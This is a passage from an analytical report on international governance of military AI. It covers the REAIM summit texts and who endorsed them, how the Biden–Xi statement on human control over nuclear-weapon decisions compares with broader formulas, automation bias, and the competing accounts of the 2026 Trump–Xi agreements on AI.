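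*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, finds the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. An expert commission that grew out of the first summit had recommended a legally binding agreement on the issue, and reluctance to sign one would explain why Pathways does not mention it. That reluctance explains less well why the drafters also dropped the milder wording from Seoul, since Britain, France and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, had accepted that wording when they endorsed the Blueprint, before endorsing Pathways without it.

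Pathways instead lists many administrative steps. It says armed forces should keep audit trails, report incidents, review operations afterwards and perhaps appoint a chief responsible AI officer, and that governments should consider exchanging visits and setting up crisis communications. Some of these steps would help outsiders judge whether an army was meeting its conditions. In paragraph 22, the governments also invite one another to "develop shared understandings regarding AI functions or capabilities", which implies that the three summits had not already produced a common way of sorting them.

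### Who endorsed the texts

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (2023) | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Absent; the organisers did not invite it |
| Blueprint for Action (2024) | 61 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Absent |
| Pathways to Action (2026) | 35 at the summit, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

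Just Security counts 57 states that endorsed the 2023 text, while Reuters reported more than 60 from The Hague. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of South Korea, the host, reports that 61 states endorsed the Seoul text and more than 90 took part in the summit.

China endorsed the 2023 Call to Action but declined the Blueprint for Action issued in Seoul. Reuters reported from The Hague that both the United States and China signed the Call to Action. Just Security's count of 57 endorsing states includes every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, and its analysis separately notes China's endorsement. Forces News, a British military news service, reported in 2024 that China had endorsed the first text and not the second. A Reuters story on the A Coruña summit, in the version carried by the Indian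 outlet ThePrint, conflicts with these reports. It states that around 60 nations, "excluding China", endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the two earlier summits, which confuses the two documents, since the Blueprint came only from Seoul.

Reuters counted 35 endorsers of Pathways among the 85 countries at the summit, and RSIS counted 40 three weeks later. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's list has 45. About two-thirds of them are European, and 24 are among NATO's 32 members. The NATO members not on the list include the United States, Poland and the three Baltic states. India and Israel are not on it either. Austria, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons and did not endorse the Call to Action, is on the list.

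The United States and China both endorsed the first text, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. Three cases are too few to show that they stopped endorsing because the texts became more demanding, and relations between the two governments also changed a good deal over the same three years.

### Why China and the United States stayed out

In their published remarks, Chinese officials did not give a reason for withholding support in Seoul. According to *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, the delegation's leader, Ma Shengkun, urged countries to respect each other's security concerns, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race. Ma also recommended risk assessments, staff training and "graded and specialized management". The foreign ministry spokesperson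 Mao Ning listed China's principles for governing AI, including a prudent attitude and a "people-centered approach". The newspaper accused Reuters and other foreign media of hyping the refusal.

Much of this could have appeared in the Blueprint, which also covers training, miscalculation and arms races. China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint is therefore poor evidence that China rejects its contents.

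The explanations for China's refusal in 2024 came from others. Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons* links the refusal to nuclear weapons in its headline, but the article quotes no Chinese official saying so. Only two months later, in Lima, Xi also affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, although in narrower words. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) told the summit's observers more generally that moving "too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave no reason for the refusal and said that "we will never have the whole world on board". Another possible reason is China's preference for dealing with the subject through the UN, which it had recommended in The Hague. But China endorsed the Call to Action at that same summit, so this preference cannot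 by itself explain the change in 2024.

For A Coruña, too, Reuters's explanations come from people outside the two governments. Several attendees and delegates thought that tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about where it would lead, had made some countries hesitate over joint agreements. Brekelmans described a prisoner's dilemma in which every government would be safer if all accepted limits, but each fears that its own limits will leave it weaker than its adversaries. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS cites worsening US–China relations and transatlantic disputes over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

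The prisoner's dilemma is a less convincing explanation for the American refusal. It would be a good reason to reject a ban on a useful weapon, but Pathways contains no such ban. Many of its steps, such as testing systems and holding commanders accountable, are already American policy, so signing would have required little change from the Pentagon. The refusal fits better with the Trump administration's general retreat from multilateral work on military AI, or with a reluctance to share information about oversight. Afina's explanation might apply to China, since Pathways invites governments to exchange details of their legal reviews and risk assessments and to consider visits to each other's facilities. These are inferences from the text and the circumstances, and neither government has confirmed them.

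### What the texts are worth without the rivals

A pessimist would say that a text cannot settle which uses are permitted between two rivals unless both have accepted it. Agreement on permitted uses is meant to lower q, the chance of a response against a state that has held back. Whether Beijing retaliates against an American project depends on what Beijing tolerates, and endorsements by France, Japan or Kenya do not change that. The United States could follow every point of the Blueprint and still have no assurance from China that this would protect it from retaliation.

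The Call to Action is the only REAIM text that both the United States and China endorsed, and it forbids nothing. If both had endorsed the Blueprint, they would have shared a prohibition on using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, but they would still have had no agreed treatment of targeting software or cyber operations. The pessimist's case therefore holds even if both governments sign in future, because the wording would also need to change.

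The case for the summits is that they give friendly governments a common vocabulary and standards. Suppose the Dutch and South Korean armies both want to buy the same targeting aid. If they agree on what a "defined use case" is and what an audit trail should record, one can rely on the other's tests and the supplier can prepare a single set of documents. UNIDIR (2026) reports practical work of this kind around the A Coruña summit. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI, and collaborators from Microsoft and Hitachi America joined a discussion of them. UNIDIR also published a report on regional consultations that covers procurement and how governments respond to incidents.

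The gain may be modest for NATO members. The alliance adopted its own principles for responsible AI in 2021, and Just Security describes a NATO review board and a certification standard meant to put them into practice. Countries outside the alliance, such as Ghana, Morocco, the Philippines and Singapore, have more to gain from a shared starting point.

Some of the vocabulary may reach China by unofficial routes. At A Coruña, UNIDIR discussed confidence-building measures between armed forces with experts from Tsinghua University in Beijing, who run a dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington. Such contacts could make a later agreement easier to draft, since negotiators would already know what the other side meant by "decision support", but the experts cannot commit their governments to anything. This possible help with drafting is the only way the defence of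 the summits supports the second premise, that Washington and Beijing accept the same sorting. Common standards among allies have other benefits, such as safer weapons and fewer accidents in joint operations.

A fourth summit is planned for Nairobi on 7–8 April 2027, according to the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026). RSIS doubted in February 2026 whether there would be one, but the plan still stood in October, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026).

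The Nairobi summit is less certain to produce a fourth text. Harjani (2026) argues in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* that the summit should stop aiming mainly for an outcome document and set up working groups to write guidelines on specific issues. The idea comes from the Political Declaration. Harjani reports that all work on the declaration paused when the US administration changed in 2025.

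The Netherlands and South Korea have taken military AI to the UN, the forum China recommended in 2023. They led General Assembly resolutions on it in 2024 and 2025, and governments held three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Harjani finds that the UN process has not yet advanced any specific areas of consensus.

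## The Biden–Xi statement: what human control over nuclear use covers

In September 2024, China declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action, which included a clause on human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a narrower commitment that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a machine may not launch them on its own. Autonomous launch is the only specific military use of AI that both governments have disavowed in their published accounts. The statement does not limit what software may do in the minutes before a leader decides.

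### The two readouts

According to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reproduces the Chinese foreign ministry's readout beside the American one. The official English version of the Chinese text uses the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. The matching wording is good evidence that the two presidents agreed on this point.

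The Chinese original is slightly more ambiguous. In the version Han and Yang wrote for the state news agency Xinhua, the clause can mean either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two sides should uphold a decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The second reading is broader, because using a weapon involves more than deciding to use it. But Beijing chose the first reading for its own English translation, so there is little reason to think it meant the second.

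The readouts differ more clearly over the next sentence. In the American text, the leaders also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The formal Chinese readout omits this sentence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a separate summary that a spokesperson released the next day, includes it in nearly the same words. So Beijing did not dispute the point, but it kept it out of the more authoritative text.

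Neither government's sentence on nuclear use mentions AI, but the surrounding passage makes it clear enough that AI is the subject. Xinhua's short English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), adds "instead of AI" after "human control". It is less clear whether the sentence also applies to older automatic systems that contain no AI.

### How the statement came about

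The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. They promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to "informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, contained a similar commitment about decisions by the US president.

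The United States then tried to bring in China. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they were about to pledge limits on AI in nuclear command and control. At the meeting, they agreed only to hold talks on AI. On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the three Western governments' commitment. The US–China talks took place in Geneva twelve days later and ended without a joint statement. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about US technology restrictions.

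In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. During the Seoul summit that September, GZERO Media (2024) wrote that, according to the White House, China had refused to commit to limits on what AI may decide.

In October, the framework that accompanied Biden's national security memorandum barred American agencies from removing humans from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This rule was stricter than the one Biden affirmed with Xi in Lima three weeks later. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called that result a big victory for Biden after months of Chinese reluctance.

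It was the first time China had taken this position, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), which reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the statement an important first step. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) includes an American comment presenting the statement as a sign that the two countries could work together responsibly while competing.

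Human control over nuclear use was a sensible place to start because agreement required little of either government. Neither had to scrap a weapon, admit inspectors or reveal how its command system works, and neither had shown any wish to let software launch its missiles. For the same reason, the agreement is limited evidence of whether they would accept restrictions on military uses of AI that they do want.

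### Four texts, two wordings

Four texts from 2023 and 2024 deal with the question in different ways, or not at all.

| Text | What it requires for nuclear weapons | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Issued it | Did not sign |
| Final Political Declaration, November 2023 | No nuclear clause | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
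| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | The February draft's requirement, "without prejudice to" the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use" them | Affirmed | Affirmed |

The longer formula comes from the 2022 paper by the three Western powers. "Informing" extends human control to the warnings and advice that reach a leader, and "executing" extends it to what happens after an order. The formula's weak point is the word "critical". Satellites have detected the heat of missile launches automatically for decades, so either automatic detection is compatible with human control or the governments were already breaking their own formula. Presumably they meant that people must check what the satellites report, but the formula doesn't specify how thoroughly.

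The Lima wording is easier to apply, because a launch usually involves one identifiable decision.

The reason for removing the clause from the Political Declaration remains unclear. The United States still supported it, since it endorsed the same formula in Seoul ten months after publishing the final Declaration. The clause may have been removed because of the governments that Washington hoped to recruit. Most of them have no nuclear weapons, so they could not carry it out. Some also want to abolish nuclear weapons and may have disliked a text that seemed to accept nuclear use as long as a human gave the order. The Blueprint's reference to a world free of nuclear weapons seems meant to address that objection.

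### From the first sensor to the missile

Suppose a submarine fires a missile at the capital of a nuclear-armed country, and the missile will land in 12 minutes. The country's response has six steps, and software could play a part in each.

1. Sensor detection: An infrared satellite picks up a bright plume over the ocean. Software separates it from sunlight, forest fires and gas flares.
2. Warning assessment: Officers compare the satellite's report with radar and with what they know about the political situation. A model could combine these sources and report a 97 per cent chance of a real attack.
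3. Option generation: Staff prepare possible responses, such as waiting, moving the leader to safety or firing at the attacker's missile bases. A program could draft the options, estimate the deaths from each and put one at the top.
4. The order: The leader decides whether to launch and, if so, which option to use.
5. Transmission: The order goes out in code to submarines and missile silos, where crews check that it is genuine. Software could choose a route around damaged communication lines or do the checking.
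6. Missile guidance: After launch, the missile's computer steers it to the target. The crew cannot call it back.

| Step | "Informing and executing" (February draft, Blueprint) | "The decision to use" (Lima) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor detection | Covered as far as it is critical | Open |
| Warning assessment | Covered | Open |
| Option generation | Covered | Open |
| The order | Covered | Covered |
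| Transmission | Covered | Open |
| Missile guidance | Unclear | Open |

The final Political Declaration would have the same entry in every row because it does not require human control of any step. Its general conditions, such as testing and oversight by senior officials, apply to a missile-warning program as they do to other military software. Whether the longer formula covers missile guidance is unclear, because steering a missile is part of executing a decision, but no nuclear power treats automatic guidance as a loss of human control.

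The Lima statement therefore covers only the fourth of the six steps, the leader's decision. It is the most important step, and a person who refuses to give the order can stop the steps that follow. But the leader does not see the missile plume or the radar screen, and knows only what the first three steps have delivered. A government could automate all three without contradicting the statement.

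The best-known case of a person preventing a possible nuclear war happened at the second step. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that an American attack would begin with so few missiles and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the warning. If software had done Petrov's job and passed the warning up, the decision to launch would still have belonged to the Soviet leadership. The Lima statement would keep that decision with people, but it would not require a person in Petrov's job.

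These early steps matter most to countries that might fire before incoming missiles land, because a government that intends to wait until it has been hit does not have to rely on a computer's estimate that an attack is under way. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe China as moving towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch on warning. If the reports are right, the steps that the Lima statement leaves open are becoming more important for China as well as for the United States.

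The word "use" narrows the statement further, because a government can raise the alert level of its forces, move mobile missile launchers out of their garages or order submarines to sea without using a nuclear weapon. If software did these things automatically, the other side might mistake them for preparations to attack. The Lima statement also doesn't cover machines that prevent a launch. A program that blocked an order it classified as forged would take some control away from humans, though a rival might welcome that.

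### A leader with two minutes

In the example, suppose that detecting the attack, assessing it and briefing the leader take six minutes, and that getting the order to the crews in time for them to fire takes another four. That leaves two of the 12 minutes for the decision. The leader sees a screen showing a 97 per cent probability of attack and a recommended response, and approves the response.

Under the plain words of the Lima statement, a human controlled the decision. The leader could have refused, and nobody was deceived about who was in charge. But most people would hesitate to call this control if the leader had no independent information, no time to question an adviser and no way to find out why the software reported such high confidence. The statement sets no minimum for information, time or explanation.

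Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because a machine gave no alert, or to follow its recommendation even when better evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students track a target and respond to changes on a set of gauges in a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

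The aid was good but imperfect, and students who relied on it caught only 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag. Students without an aid caught 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although correct gauges were in front of them.

The students' behaviour on a desktop simulator may not show how a president would act in a nuclear crisis. The students had little at stake, and nuclear officers train for years and know that warning systems produce false alarms. People can also trust machines too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with human or AI advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to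 over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. Training could therefore help, although heads of government are unlikely to be experts on the software used to brief them.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew approved the shot, which killed both airmen. The British inquiry reported that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Humans were in control throughout, in the sense that the Biden–Xi statement requires.

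Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that developers have little data for training or testing AI nuclear warning software, because nuclear command systems operate in highly sensitive environments. A model may do well in simulations and fail in a real crisis, or an enemy may corrupt its training data so that it fails to detect certain threats. They add that operators under pressure are more likely to rely on a model's recommendations because these can look more objective than a person's.

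There is a serious argument on the other side, which is that better software would produce fewer false alarms in the first place. Both claims fit into a small formula. Let f be the number of false alarms per year that reach a leader, and m the share of them that the leader mistakes for real attacks and answers with a launch. The expected number of mistaken launches per year is then

f × m

In a hypothetical case, one false alarm reaches the leader every ten years, so f is 0.1, and the leader is fooled one time in twenty, so m is 0.05. That gives one mistaken launch in 200 years on average. If new software halves the false alarms, but its good record makes the leader four times as likely to believe the ones that remain, the product of f and m rises from 0.005 to 0.01, or one mistaken launch in 100 years. The software would make the country safer only if the leader became less than twice as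 likely to believe a false alarm.

Nobody knows the values of f and m, and the formula leaves out real attacks that the software might miss. But it shows why requiring a human to decide is not enough to keep the danger low. Having a human decide can keep m below 1, but how far below depends on the design of the warning system, which the Lima statement does not specify.

The available time also affects m. Software that analyses radar data in ten seconds instead of two minutes could give the leader longer to think. Or the government could use the saved time to shorten the whole procedure, and its rivals could respond by speeding up theirs. The Lima statement permits either use. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at the 2026 Nuclear Ban Forum feared the second outcome, with a warning that AI could leave leaders less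 time to weigh their options and calm a crisis.

### An order given in advance

A leader might also decide before the attack happens. The Soviet Union did something like this with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. That may have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch on a doubtful warning, because they could wait without losing the chance to respond.

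David Hoffman describes the Soviet Perimeter system in *The Dead Hand* (2009), partly from the recollections of officers who worked on it. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the flash, tremors and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether it could still reach the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, launch authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. According to Hoffman, the Soviets considered but rejected a version without the officers.

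The version with officers probably meets the Lima standard, since somebody has to act before the missiles launch. But this is an uncomfortable kind of control, because the officers in the bunker cannot contact anyone, know only what the sensors detect, and may have orders to launch whenever the conditions are met. Britain has a related arrangement without the machine. Each prime minister writes sealed letters instructing submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister decides in advance, but a commander reads the letter and judges whether it is time to act on it.

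Whether the fully automatic version complies with the Lima statement is a hard question. A government could argue that it does, because the leader decided to retaliate and the machine only carried out that decision once the conditions were met. A critic would reply that the machine made the decision, because no person judged whether the tremors came from bombs or an earthquake. The critic's reading is better, since "maintain human control" suggests that somebody can still change course, and a dead leader cannot. But the government's argument isn't absurd, because the statement does not specify when the human decision has to take place or how specific it must be.

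It is also unclear whether the rule applies to such a system. Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" in the nuclear context for systems trained on large datasets, not systems that follow preprogrammed rules. By that definition, a 1980s machine that launches when three sensors are triggered is not AI. The Lima sentence, read literally, would still cover it, because it requires human control without mentioning what would replace that control. Xinhua's paraphrase, which includes the words "instead of AI", might not. In any case, Russia, which inherited Perimeter, is not a party to the statement.

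The Lima statement clearly rules out a small number of designs, above all a model that decides to launch without any human involvement. A system that follows a leader's standing order is a borderline case, and the statement permits a leader to approve a system's recommendation in two minutes. An outsider would also find it hard to tell these arrangements apart.

### Later texts on the same point

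A month after the Lima statement, Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act mentions how weapon systems function, how crews confirm that an order is genuine, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. It therefore covers the transmission of orders, which the Lima statement does not address, but has no comparable provision on assessing warnings or drafting options. It is also a policy statement with no penalty. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 has a firmer rule that would ban AI in decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, the same step the Lima statement concentrates on.

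Mexico proposed a much wider text at the United Nations in 2025. The first operative paragraph of the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. The resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also takes note of the Lima statement and the longer British and French formula, and expresses concern about automation bias and shorter response times.

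The resolution is not binding. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

| Nuclear-armed state | Vote | Position on the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first |
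| North Korea, Israel | Against | – |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers |
| India | Abstained | AI might improve command and control; key concepts remain unsettled |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Too narrow, and neglects differences between nuclear states |

These votes were compatible with support for human control. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered in October on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, the three governments declined to support the resolution but, in the same paragraph, repeated their promise about "informing and executing" decisions. The Trump administration was then in office, so the statement is good evidence that the wider commitment had outlasted Biden, at least until that October. The administration later rescinded the framework that turned the commitment into a rule for American agencies. India told the committee that humans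 would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

The disagreement was over the steps before and after the final decision. A rule on that decision would have constrained the nuclear powers little, and several of them had already accepted one. A demand for oversight of the whole system raises the question of what they may automate, and their wish to credit AI with benefits suggests that they want to keep automation as an option. China's abstention is consistent with this explanation, since the resolution cites the Lima affirmation but goes well beyond it.

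Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes the American vote as part of a broader campaign. The Trump administration also voted against a general resolution on military AI, although the United States had supported a similar one in 2024, under Biden. It told the committee that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. On this account, the United States was objecting partly to the UN as a forum, which would make the vote weaker evidence about nuclear policy.

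Some of the countries that supported the resolution had doubts about it too. Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened the draft to win over nuclear states that then "elected to turn their back". Switzerland complained that the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons specifically, and thought it could have included more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it thought the text did not balance risks and opportunities. Mennesson and Harjani defend the resolution as a starting point that puts the subject on the UN's agenda, but concede that nobody has yet settled how to define human control or what counts as oversight.

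The 2026 NPT review conference was the obvious place to settle some of these questions, because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all belong to the treaty. It ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome document. According to Perry World House, the chair could not get consensus even after cutting the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Nothing on AI could have passed, so the failure is weak evidence of whether the five would accept a common rule on AI.

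Perry World House nevertheless considers AI a more promising subject for nuclear cooperation than traditional arms control. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could shape systems that will still be under development for years. Much of the testing practice for AI is also public because companies developed it, so negotiators could refer to it without exposing classified programmes. These are reasons to think governments could extend the Lima rule to warning and decision support, but the votes in New York suggest that they do not want to.

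The latest appeal came from countries without nuclear weapons. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, the 75 states committed to a complete ban on nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the UN conference.

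## Whether Washington and Beijing have accepted the same rule

Two governments share a rule if each accepts it, each knows that the other accepts it, and both mean the same thing by it. If two neighbours agree not to play loud music late at night, but one thinks "late" begins at ten and the other at midnight, both can keep the agreement as they understand it and still disagree about whether loud music is allowed at eleven.

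When rivals deter each other, that kind of misunderstanding can lead one to respond against the other even though the other thought it was complying. Suppose Beijing reads a rule as allowing a certain drone, Washington reads it as forbidding the drone, and Washington responds to half of the breaches it sees. If Beijing builds the drone in good faith, the chance of a response is 0.5, the same as if it had broken the rule on purpose. In the inequality G < (p − q) × L, p and q are then equal, so the right-hand side is zero. For that drone, following the rule as Beijing understands it does not make a response any less likely.

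The Lima statement mostly meets this test. Both governments published the same words on nuclear use, so each accepted the rule and knew that the other had. They presumably agree on its core, that no machine may launch nuclear weapons on its own, even if they have never settled what else it covers. In 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI in general and, according to the American account, conventional war.

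### Beijing in May and Washington in September

The Beijing summit produced a plan to hold talks on AI and a phrase for the overall relationship. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the two governments define strategic stability differently. American nuclear specialists usually mean that neither side would gain by striking first, while Chinese officials apply the term to the whole relationship, including trade, drug enforcement and Taiwan.

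By September, the American wording had become "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same as the Chinese. But in Chinese diplomacy "respect" usually includes respect for what Beijing calls its core interests, above all its claim to Taiwan, and nothing suggests that Washington adopted that meaning.

Something similar may have happened with AI. In July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian referred to an "important consensus" on AI between the two leaders (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus*, 2026) but did not say what it was. By then, the only agreement on AI that both governments had confirmed was to hold talks. Fudan University nevertheless credits the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published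 by DigiChina at Stanford, calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

The September summit in Washington produced more. The White House announced the channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of the technology. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry announced the same two things and added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. Both governments published these points, so they meet the same standard as the Lima statement. But they are arrangements for talking, and neither government attached a rule on what armed forces may do with AI.

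An incident channel could still help with the second part of the test, knowing what the other side accepts. If a software fault caused an American drone to fire on a Chinese patrol boat, Washington could call within ten minutes to tell Beijing that nobody ordered the attack and that it too regards the attack as a failure. For this to work, both sides need to know when to call and what to disclose, and Berkowitz found neither point clear. The other side also has to take the call, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off the American coast.

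The next round of the dialogue was due by November. The announcement may have referred to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, as a Yonhap report in The Korea Times suggested at the time, so it is unclear whether officials held a separate session.

### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

The public has three accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed about AI on 19 November 2026.

| Account | Form | What it covers | What it requires |
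|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 19 November | Interview with NBC | AI in general | "Minimum guardrails", with no definition |
| Chinese government, 19 November | Readout | AI in general | That AI "always remains under human control" |
| Bessent, 20 November | Interview with CNBC | Military decisions made with AI | Human involvement, and no autonomous AI in "major military actions" |

Only Bessent mentioned a military rule. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This suggests that the two had not just settled a specific rule for their armed forces, though human involvement could be one of the guardrails Trump had in mind.

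The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's view, whereas it uses the words "the two sides agreed" for a plan to develop the relationship. Xi had made the same point in Washington two months earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026), so the sentence doesn't show that anything new happened in Shenzhen.

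Bessent had worked with Chinese officials on the incident channel before the September summit, so he was in a good position to know what the leaders had agreed. But he was also promoting the results of the trip on television, and as Treasury secretary he does not run the armed forces that would have to follow the rule. The White House published a fact sheet that day, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), but Reuters attributed the military rule to Bessent's interview and cited no written text. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

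The Chinese omission is not a denial. After Lima, Beijing left a sentence on military AI out of its formal readout but included it in a separate summary the next day. It is unclear whether Beijing has publicly confirmed Bessent's rule anywhere. The three accounts would be consistent if Trump and Xi agreed in general terms that people should stay in charge of AI, and Bessent then presented this as a rule for military operations. If so, the United States has announced a rule that China has not clearly accepted.

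In a smaller example of the same problem, the official English version of the Chinese readout from Shenzhen uses "artificial intelligence", although by the American account both countries had agreed in September to say "super intelligence".

### What the rule would add to Lima

If China did accept Bessent's rule, it would be the first US–China rule on AI in conventional war, and would cover far more of what armed forces do with AI than the Lima statement. How much more depends on which of Bessent's sentences one takes as the rule. In the interview, which AsiaOne carried, Bessent worded it in three ways:

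- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Four hypothetical cases show how far apart they are.

| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Autonomous for major military actions" | "Launched without a human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone destroys one tank without an operator's approval | Forbidden | Allowed, if one tank is not "major" | Allowed, if one tank is not "major" |
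| A ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A general orders an air campaign, and software then picks 400 targets that nobody checks | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Software starts a cyberattack on a national power grid by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden, if this is a "military action" | Forbidden, if this is a "military operation" |

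The first wording is probably too broad for Bessent to have meant literally. Many navies already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a person would be too slow, and neither government has proposed giving them up. The last wording is close to the Lima rule because it focuses on a single decision at the start. This works less well for conventional war, because an air campaign involves thousands of smaller decisions after the order to begin, and those are the ones armies are most interested in giving to software.

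Three of the terms need definitions, including "major", which could refer to the number of troops, the expected deaths, the value of the target or the risk of escalation. An action can be major by one of these measures but not by another. For example, sinking one unmanned boat in the Taiwan Strait might kill nobody but still start a war.

"Involved" is weaker than "control", the word in the Lima statement. An officer who approves a list of 400 targets in two minutes is involved, and the technician who switched the software on that morning arguably is too.

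The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. A Chinese official who understood the term as researchers do, to mean a machine that surpasses people, could conclude that the rule applies to no weapon now in service.

### China's position in its own documents

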